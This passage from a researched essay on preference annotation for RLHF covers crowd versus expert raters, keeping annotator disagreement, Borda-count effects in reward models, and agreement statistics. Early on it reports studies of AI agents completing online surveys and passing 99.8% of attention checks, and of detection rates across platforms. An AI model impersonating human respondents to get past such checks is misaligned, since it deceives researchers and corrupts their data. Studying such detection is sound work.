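The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a language model. Clicking on the better of two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less temptation to use a model, though reading two long answers carefully is still work. Some projects, including NVIDIA's, also ask for a written reason for each choice, which a model can generate too.

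Annotators who secretly let a model choose for them would probably get higher consensus scores, because models tend to agree with one another more often than people do, as in the *TaP* comparison. A platform that rewarded agreement could promote these annotators.

More recent tests concern AI agents that complete whole surveys on their own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that one such agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a check is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a platform that tracks each participant's identity and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it.

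Estimates of how often this happens vary widely by platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial stake and noted that outsiders cannot test its detection tool. An independent study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026), gave the same survey to people in person and on seven platforms. Its five best tests flagged 2.4% of the people surveyed in person, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

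Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the worst platform, on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). The results for Prolific suggest that a platform that verifies its members can keep most agents out. But Zhang, Walatka and their co-authors warn that their tests may miss people who use a model to improve their own answers, which is closer to what Veselovsky and colleagues found. These studies all looked at surveys and summaries, so the rate among paid preference annotators could be quite different.

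### English teachers and crowd workers on the same stories

Even with attentive human annotators, a requester needs to know whether skill makes a difference. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) is the best-known early test. It used 200 prompts from a Reddit forum for short fiction, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 language model that often went off topic. The researchers cut every story to at most 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

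Three English teachers rated the same stories through the same interface. They rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. In a further experiment, new crowd workers saw both stories for a prompt side by side. The average ratings were as follows, with the human stories first in each cell and GPT-2 second:

| | Workers, separately | Workers, side by side | Teachers, separately |
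|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.82 / 2.54 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 4.38 / 3.73 |
| Enjoyment | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 | 3.48 / 2.99 | 3.69 / 2.96 |
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.83 / 3.82 | 4.50 / 4.56 |

(The ranges come from repeating the human-story task with different workers on three days.)

Workers who saw one kind of story at a time barely distinguished human stories from GPT-2's, and on some days they rated GPT-2 slightly higher for grammar or enjoyment. The teachers saw a large difference in everything except grammar, where GPT-2 was competent. Yet a requester who chose between the two groups by their agreement scores would have hired the workers. On the human stories, the first day's workers had alphas of 0.21 for grammar, 0.14 for coherence, 0.27 for relevance and 0.11 for enjoyment, while the teachers had 0.19, 0.14, 0.25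 and −0.01.

The teachers did agree with one another more than the workers did on one important measure, the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where their alpha was 0.54 and the workers' was 0.10. Those stories ranged from relevant to far off the subject, so careful readers could agree on their relevance. The human stories were mostly coherent and relevant, so the differences between them were small.

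It is harder to say how much of the gap came from skill. The teachers had read 200 human stories before they saw any by GPT-2, and they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) repeated the experiment with other teachers who rated the GPT-2 stories first, and they too preferred the human ones. The order of the two sets is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these teachers also had far more practice than a typical crowd worker.

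Pay and haste are also part of the explanation. Karpinska and colleagues paid workers $0.20 per story, assuming each would take 50 to 55 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. A worker who read at the teachers' speed would have earned about $8 to $10 an hour, half of what the teachers earned. About 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. High approval rates did not screen these workers out, probably because requesters rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

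In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who depended on the platform for a full-time income, describes the work as typically underpaid. Some of what looks like a lack of skill in crowd data may therefore be a reasonable response to low pay.

The side-by-side result matters most for preference labels, which are side-by-side comparisons. When workers could compare the stories directly, they also rated GPT-2 well below the human writers on everything but grammar. Preference labelling therefore already includes the fix that worked best in this study. But GPT-2's stories were often incoherent, so the workers only had to pick out bad writing. The experiment offers little evidence about choosing between two good stories. Newer tests with stronger models are more informative about that.

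The evidence it does offer counts against the skill view. The teachers' alphas for enjoyment were −0.01 and −0.07, so they agreed no better than chance on which stories within each set were more enjoyable. When two of them met to discuss the other three qualities in 60 of the most disputed stories, they reached a consensus on about 80%. Some of the disputes came from a lapse by one teacher or from missing background knowledge. In others, the teachers had to decide whether slang that suited the story counted as bad grammar. Karpinska and colleagues left enjoyment out of the meeting because they considered it too subjective.

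### Professional translators and crowd workers

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) offers a cleaner comparison, in translation, because crowd workers and professional translators used the same scale. Both groups scored every segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). The segments came from a 2020 competition in translating news from English to German and from Chinese to English. Each language pair had ten entries, including two or three by human translators.

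A separate group of professionals gave no overall score. They highlighted each error in a segment and labelled its type and severity. Most major errors, such as a mistranslation, cost five points and most minor ones cost one, so the best translation had the lowest total. Some of the resulting ranks differ dramatically:

| Entry | Official competition | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
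|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator B, Chinese to English | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP (machine), Chinese to English | 8th of 9 | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10th of 10 | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked a machine first for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check against the source. Their main evidence is the human paraphrase, an existing German translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals recognised that it was still correct. Several automatic scoring programs also matched the professionals' rankings better than the official human scores did.

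The comparison is imperfect because each segment got three professional scores but only one crowd score. More crowd scores would reduce random error but would not remove a shared preference for literal wording. The official English-to-German ranking, which put the paraphrase last, also came from a mix of researchers and translators rather than an untrained crowd.

Later competitions adopted error marking by professionals as their standard. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives its agreement scores as 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, well above those of simpler methods. These results apply only partly to poetry. Someone who knows both languages can check a translation against its source and point to the wrong word, and most of the major errors were of this kind. The moon poem has no source text,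 so an expert's objection to a stale image is harder to verify than a mistranslation.

### Cost, scarcity and house taste

Published figures suggest that experts cost only modestly more than crowd workers for short texts, although critics of the skill view object that experts are expensive. Karpinska and colleagues spent $144 on crowd workers to rate 200 stories, $187.50 on teachers they knew, and $262.50 on certified teachers they hired through a freelance site. The certified teachers also preferred the human stories. At roughly $20 an hour and the reading speed of the teachers they knew, three judgements on each of 40,000 pairs of such stories would take about 5,200 hours and cost about $105,000. Published poets would presumably charge more, and long technical answers take longer to read.

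The shortage of experts is the more serious problem. Those 5,200 hours are more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person, and a project that needs skilled readers of verse in 20 languages may struggle to find them. One compromise is to use experts only where crowds do badly. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work which found that crowds could rate most aspects of a text but that experts were needed for repetition and usefulness. It also cites evidence that crowd workers judge generated text more by its form than its content, so polished responses with little substance are good candidates for expert review.

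A small panel also gives each member's habits more weight. Of the six professionals who marked Chinese-to-English errors, the most lenient recorded 29% fewer error points than average and the harshest 26% more. To keep a harsh translator from putting any one version at a disadvantage, Freitag and colleagues had each translator mark all ten versions of the same documents, and rotated the documents through every possible group of three translators. This doesn't correct for a taste that all six share, and people who have the same training and were selected by the same company may well share one.

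In the interview, Chen says that AI companies must choose among different ideas of good visual design, such as minimalism or 3D animation, and that those with "more taste" will produce better models. A company buying labels can reasonably choose a style for its product, just as a magazine does. But labels from annotators who fit that style measure how well a response matches it, and a reader with different tastes has no reason to accept them as a measure of quality in general.

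This also complicates one of Surge's signals, whether a model improves after training on a person's work. A developer can run tests to check a model's code, but somebody has to read its poems, and Chen says Surge prefers to measure progress through evaluations by its own expert annotators. If those annotators all dislike rhyming couplets, a model trained on their choices will write fewer couplets, and they will score the change as an improvement.

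## The view that disagreement is information to keep

If a parent and a poetry editor want different goldfish poems, a developer can also record both preferences and leave the choice for later. On this view, a good dataset shows how people's judgments were distributed, and a single label is a poor record of a 60–40 split.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, used medical text to make an early case for keeping disagreement. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another described how, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War against the insects that carry typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this sentence. A careful reader can infer from it that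 antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state this, and a majority label would hide the ambiguity.

Aroyo and Welty therefore recorded how many votes each relation received for each sentence. They also gave each sentence a clarity score, which is the number of votes for the top relation divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts for all relations. The score is 1 if all workers agree and about 0.71 if they split evenly between two relations. Mistakes on unclear sentences then count less when a program is trained on the data.

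They distrusted detailed guidelines because they found that such guidelines raised agreement without improving quality. One project's guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in "the nation's capital" even though the sentence was about her escaping it.

They also found that experts did no better than the crowd. Across 12 medical relations, the experts averaged 79% accuracy and the crowd 81%. That result depends on a single relation, "associated with", on which the experts scored 31% and the crowd 87%. Without it, the experts average 84% and the crowd 80%. The experts often marked a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express it.

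Aroyo and Welty claim that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative". The case for keeping conflicting labels doesn't depend on this claim, because the DDT sentence is unclear on any theory of truth. But it requires evidence that splits reflect more than careless mistakes, whose effect would shrink as more people answered.

### Splits that persist with more raters

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for that evidence. They showed crowd workers pairs of sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. Fifty people rated each pair on a sliding scale. After removing unreliable workers and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

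For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, representing one right answer plus noise. The second could combine several bell curves, representing groups of people with different answers. If the extra groups were accidents of who took part, the second model should have predicted the ten unseen ratings worse than the first. It rarely predicted them worse and often predicted them better.

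In 20% of the pairs, the second group had more than a fifth of the weight. For example, people disagreed over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. The study supports keeping the spread of judgments, although most pairs had one consensus.

Raters disagreed more when they were given more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, partly because longer passages are more tiring to judge. Their raters were judging what sentences mean, where one might expect a right answer. Preferences between poems leave at least as much room for lasting disagreement.

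Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels that arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people hold different views or several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all hold. Slips of attention count as errors, not variation. The idea has since spread widely, and a literature review by Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) calls treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

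### What to record and how to score it

Plank asks dataset builders to publish every annotator's labels, document how they collected them and, where they can do so responsibly, describe the annotators' backgrounds. In *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) apply these recommendations to preference data, which they compare to a survey. They argue that a developer should define the population the model will serve, recruit annotators to match it and report who those annotators were. They also cite an analysis that found major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

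This view changes what counts as a good set of labels. Five poetry editors may agree closely and still be a poor sample of the people who will ask a chatbot for poems. Their agreement would raise kappa, but a survey researcher would ask which of those people the sample left out.

A model trained on such data also needs a different test. The *LeWiDi* ("Learning With Disagreements") competitions have developed several. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants could predict the distribution of labels for an item or each annotator's label. One item asked annotators to rate, from 1 to 6, how sarcastic it is to answer "hi" when Steve says "hi!". Four people answered 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the target distribution was 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3.

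For yes-or-no labels, the organisers add up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If annotators split 60–40 and a model predicts 80–20, each gap is 0.2 and the distance is 0.4. Ordinary accuracy would count the prediction as correct because the model picked the majority label. For graded scales, a different distance penalises a prediction of 2 less than a prediction of 6 when the answer was 1.

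### How a reward model combines divided preferences

Standard RLHF data usually has no place for any of this. The reward model sees the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not who chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context and worked out what the Bradley–Terry formula does without it. They proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that gives each option its average chance of beating the others:

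$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

where *n* is the number of options. (Their definition differs by a constant and a scaling factor, which do not affect the ranking.)

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. All annotators are consistent and make no mistakes. If a response's score is the sum of its win rates against the other two, A scores 1.2 (60% against B and 60% against C), B scores 1.4 (40% against A and 100% against C), and C scores 0.4 (40% against A and 0% against B). B gets the highest score, although a majority ranks A first.

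Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons puts B about 0.31 points above A, and A about 1.24 points above C. The reward model then gets the majority wrong on A and B:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

This happens because each response gets only one score. B scores far above C because everyone prefers it to C, while A scores slightly above C because only 60% prefer it to C. Scores that fit both results can't also keep A above B, so B ends up ahead.

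### Whether the Borda result is unfair

Someone choosing one poem for the whole group could reasonably pick B, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. The example therefore doesn't prove that RLHF is unfair. The theorem identifies the voting rule that developers are using, mostly without having chosen it, but leaves open whether a different rule would be fairer.

C's effect on the result is harder to defend. If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. In RLHF, the options are the responses the developer sampled, so the choice of weak responses can change which of two good styles ranks higher.

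Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% could pretend to rank C above B. The totals would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A, their favourite, would win. An annotator who sees a few scattered pairs would find this hard alone, but an organised group might manage it.

Comparisons also fail to record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys 80% of users by one point and benefits the other 20% by 20 points. Including it helps by 3.2 points on average, but answers that include it lose the comparison by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover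 the average benefit from such choices alone, however many choices it has. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it favours whoever has the most extreme ones.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options and a reward model that can give each option any score. Real preference datasets often have a single pair per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to the next. Borda count therefore only approximates how a real reward model handles disagreement among annotators.

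### Predicting individuals, juries and ranges of reward

One alternative is to predict each annotator's labels separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a text classifier with a shared body and a small separate output for each annotator. The shared body learns from everyone's labels, while each output learns one person's habits from the items that person labelled. In tests on hate speech and six emotions, the classifier predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority votes on all seven tasks. The spread of its predictions also tracked disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

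Modeling a separate output for every person takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This gave better results than majority votes or individual models, with less computation.

Even when a model predicts each annotator's label separately, someone has to decide whose labels count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit. The person deploying the system specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, or mostly members of a group that online abuse often targets. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new comment and averages the predicted labels. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.

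Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's default mix of annotators, and this and other differences changed 14% of the classifications. A developer could do the same for poems by choosing, say, three poetry editors and nine parents. Critics could then at least see what taste the product reflects and dispute it.

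These methods depend on how well a model can predict a particular person's labels, and the *LeWiDi* results were mixed. In a dataset of social media posts labelled for irony by 506 annotators, always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time. The best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Systems did much better on a dataset where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers.

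Examples of an annotator's past labels helped the leading system, which used a large language model, a great deal, while demographic details hardly helped it at all. Information about nationality and ethnicity did improve some smaller models. If the first result holds for poems, a developer would learn more from which poems someone has liked before than from their age or gender.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that does not need to know who the annotators are. Their reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and

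$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, A wins only 64%. A wide range can therefore flag a response that people judge in different ways.

They tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model was not told which instruction applied. The text itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method had therefore detected the hidden difference in instructions, but that difference was large, and differences in taste may be much harder to detect.

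A developer can also be cautious and score each response near the bottom of the range. In the same experiments, this made one version of the reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. For poetry, it could give verse that nobody dislikes a higher score than verse that some readers love.

### Several acceptable answers to one prompt

All these methods start from a choice or a rating, but people may find several responses good. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that forcing people to choose one response hides the fact that they would accept others. They had a language model generate prompts about recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Twenty Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three raters.

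For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of raters. For one prompt about a village proverb, all three raters accepted a response that gave practical cultural advice, and two also accepted one that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner discards such alternatives, and that the losing answers often reflect a coherent local point of view.

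The 79% is weak evidence that participants shared a view of which responses were good. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved responses. The acceptance rate alone is therefore enough to produce the 79%. The written reasons are better evidence of a shared view, but the paper presents only a few examples.

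Acceptability also differs from preference. A parent may find both goldfish poems acceptable but prefer to read one of them aloud. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and an ordinary one would not necessarily reject the runner-up, because it could score both responses highly. But their study supports asking annotators whether the losing response was good enough, which a plain preference label does not record.

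### One answer, mistaken labels and cost

Critics object that a deployed model still has to give one answer. Gordon and colleagues agree that no classifier can please everyone and that "we have to make a choice". Xu and colleagues compare the choice to that of a court, which issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it. A developer who keeps the conflicting labels still has to choose, but can do so later, knowing whose views the choice overrides, and can change it without collecting new data.

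A chatbot might also give different users different poems. This requires predicting the taste of people who never labelled anything. *LeWiDi* did not test this, because every annotator in its test data also appeared in the training data.

A more practical worry is that keeping every label also keeps the mistakes. According to Plank, separating errors from real variation is an open problem. Aroyo and Welty flag workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are over 90% effective at identifying poor work. Requiring both conditions protects workers who share a minority taste, but a lone poetry editor among crowd workers would still look careless.

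*VariErr*, one of the *LeWiDi* datasets, offers a more direct way to separate errors from variation. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, then judged whether each label and explanation made sense. A label with no valid reason is probably an error, while two conflicting labels with good reasons are variation. The method is slow, requiring 7,732 judgments for 1,933 explanations. It also only partly suits preference labels, since a reader can like a poem without being able to say why.

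The most serious objection to recording a full distribution is the cost of collecting enough labels. If readers split 60–40 on a pair of poems, three annotators will be unanimous 28% of the time, and a majority of five will favour the less popular poem 32% of the time. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the relative spread of answers settled. At the teachers' pay and reading speed, going from three judgements to 20 on each of 40,000 story pairs would raise the cost from about $105,000 to about $700,000. The original budget would cover 20 judgements on only 6,000 pairs. *Who and What?* (2026) fully supports keeping disagreement but concedes that collecting many labels per item is a problem for groups with little funding.

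Studies of how to divide a fixed budget between items and ratings per item have reached different answers for different goals. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons between two models can be more repeatable with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. It did not test larger numbers of ratings per document, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of collecting 20. Both studies concern testing models, and the best balance for training a reward model may be different.

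Keeping labels that a project has already paid for costs almost nothing. NVIDIA at first published only average ratings for HelpSteer2, but later released the individual ones. Predicting each annotator's labels can work with few labels per item, as long as each annotator labels many items. The hate-speech data that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used had only about three labels per post, but its 18 annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. A preference dataset could support the same approach if it included an anonymous annotator identifier with each choice and each annotator labelled enough pairs.

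## How often annotators disagree about preferences, and why

The number of votes a pair of responses needs depends on how often annotators disagree and why. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) reported that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries. The annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about as often. When Anthropic built its helpful and harmless dataset in 2022, its researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs. On MT-Bench, a 2023 set of test questions for chatbots, people agreed with one another 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

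More recent figures cover a wider range of tasks. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). People compared research ideas from AI systems in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), and six people compared chatbot answers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues analysed two datasets, including MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each.

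| Who judged what | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers, summaries, 2020 | 73% | 0.46 (converted) |
| InstructGPT annotators, 2022 | 73% | 0.46 (converted) |
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers, 2022 | 63% | 0.26 (converted) |
| MT-Bench, without ties, 2023 | 81% | 0.62 (converted) |
| MultiPref, 2024 | – | 0.27 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, ties allowed, 2025 | 59% | 0.40 |
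| Experts on research reports, 2026 | 71% | 0.43 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover*, ties allowed, 2026 | 44% | – |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, ties allowed, 2026 | – | 0.47 |

The converted values assume a choice between two responses in which annotators pick each side equally often. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the kappa formula reduces to

$$\kappa = 2p_o - 1,$$

so 73% becomes 0.46 and 63% becomes 0.26. The research reports fit this well, since 2 × 0.714 − 1 is 0.428, the kappa their team reports. The shortcut fails when one label dominates. Two annotators who checked 200 pairs of test items for *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, agreed on all but one, yet their kappa was 0.

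### Why the rates are hard to compare

Ties account for much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of disagreements between annotators comparing chatbot answers were between one who called a tie and one who picked a side. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Annotators who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time.

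That second way of counting overstates agreement because it treats only opposite verdicts as disagreement, so someone who calls every pair a tie never disagrees with anyone. Two people who choose at random among A, B and a tie will avoid opposite verdicts 78% of the time. The students who relabelled the Anthropic pairs avoided them 81% of the time, compared with the 68% expected if they had chosen at random but used each option as often as they did.

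Filtering also raises measured agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev scored each choice from −2 (A much better) to 2 (B much better) and called a pair ambiguous if its two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. Dropping these pairs, 13% of the total, raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, much as NVIDIA's filters did. A team can also exclude annotators. The alpha of 0.47 for chatbot answers covers five of the six annotators, because the team left out the one who agreed least with the rest.

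Annotators also disagree more when the two responses are closer in quality, even when they are equally careful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point gap in score means that annotators choose the better response 88% of the time, so two annotators agree 79% of the time. With a half-point gap, they choose the better response 62% of the time, and agreement falls to 53%. A project that pairs a strong model with a weak one will therefore report higher agreement than one that pairs two strong models, and agreement may fall over the years simply because the responses have improved.

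Agreement also varies with subject matter. On the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.35 for the arts and 0.37 for daily life. The low figure for daily life suggests that low agreement isn't limited to questions of artistic taste.

### Weak agreement and a precise average

A low kappa describes pairs of annotators, and it is compatible with a very reliable average. Suppose a developer compares models A and B, and every reader picks A's response with a probability of 62%, whatever the prompt. Two readers agree with probability

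$$0.62^2 + 0.38^2 = 0.53.$$

Each reader picks A 62% of the time, so two readers would agree 53% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement is also 53%, so kappa is zero. Yet 1,000 independent votes measure A's win rate to within about three percentage points, so the developer can be confident that readers prefer model A overall.

Those votes say nothing about which of A's responses are unusually good, because in this example readers like all of them equally. When pairs do differ, collecting more votes on each pair helps. A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of an average of *k* votes when a single vote has reliability *r*:

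$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

If MultiPref's kappa of 0.27 is taken as the reliability of one vote, the average of its four votes has a reliability of about 0.59, and an average of 20 votes would reach 0.88. Adding votes would not make individual annotators disagree less often.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a real example of a stable average in *LLMAdBench*. They studied where readers would tolerate an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement at the front, early, late or at the end of each answer. People then compared every pair of positions, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked.

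To test the result, the team randomly split the conversations in half and used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula to score the four positions in each half. They then correlated the two sets of scores and corrected for each set using only half the data. Across 100 splits, this split-half reliability was 0.975 for overall preference with the sponsored mark and 0.966 without it, and readers clearly disliked advertisements at the front.

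Each comparison received only one human label, so the dataset cannot show how often two of its annotators would agree. But individual labels were hard to predict. Choosing among three options, the best model matched 51% of labels with the sponsored mark and 56% without it across all six questions annotators answered.

The high reliability shows that another sample of conversations would probably give the same ranking, but it doesn't show that another group of readers would. The split was by conversation, so the habits of the same 12 annotators, all students and researchers, could affect both halves. The scores also only had to rank four positions, which is much easier than scoring thousands of different poems.

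Confusing individual agreement with the reliability of the average can also distort judgements about reward models. The research-report team treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy. This is correct only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. If experts divide in the same proportion on every pair, 71.4% agreement implies an 83 to 17 split. A model that always picked the more popular response would then match a single expert 83% of the time. The true limit is between 71.4% and 83%, so the team's own model, at 65.7%, may have more room for improvement than the team suggests.

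### Ten causes of disagreement

Agreement rates do not show why people disagree, so Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, including the votes that NVIDIA had discarded. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators chose different winners, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

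The team developed a list of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled another 50 from each to see whether they could apply the list consistently. The final list has ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | A request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
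| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
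| Refusals | Capability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One refusal or another | Two ways to deflect a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | Two conflicting algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

(The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.)

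Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Developers already knew that annotators favour longer responses on average, but the table shows that individual annotators also differ over how long a response should be. Refusals account for much more of the disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Disagreement over the two goldfish poems would fall under aesthetic taste. That category looks fairly small, but most prompts don't ask for creative writing, so its share among disputed poems must be far higher.

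Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and their finding that errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disputes in either dataset supports this. But they inferred the causes from the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder can nearly always find a stylistic reason for a split, even if the real cause was that an annotator was tired. The three coders also agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The table is therefore better evidence of what people could reasonably disagree about than of why these annotators disagreed.

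### What reward models and machine judges do with disputed pairs

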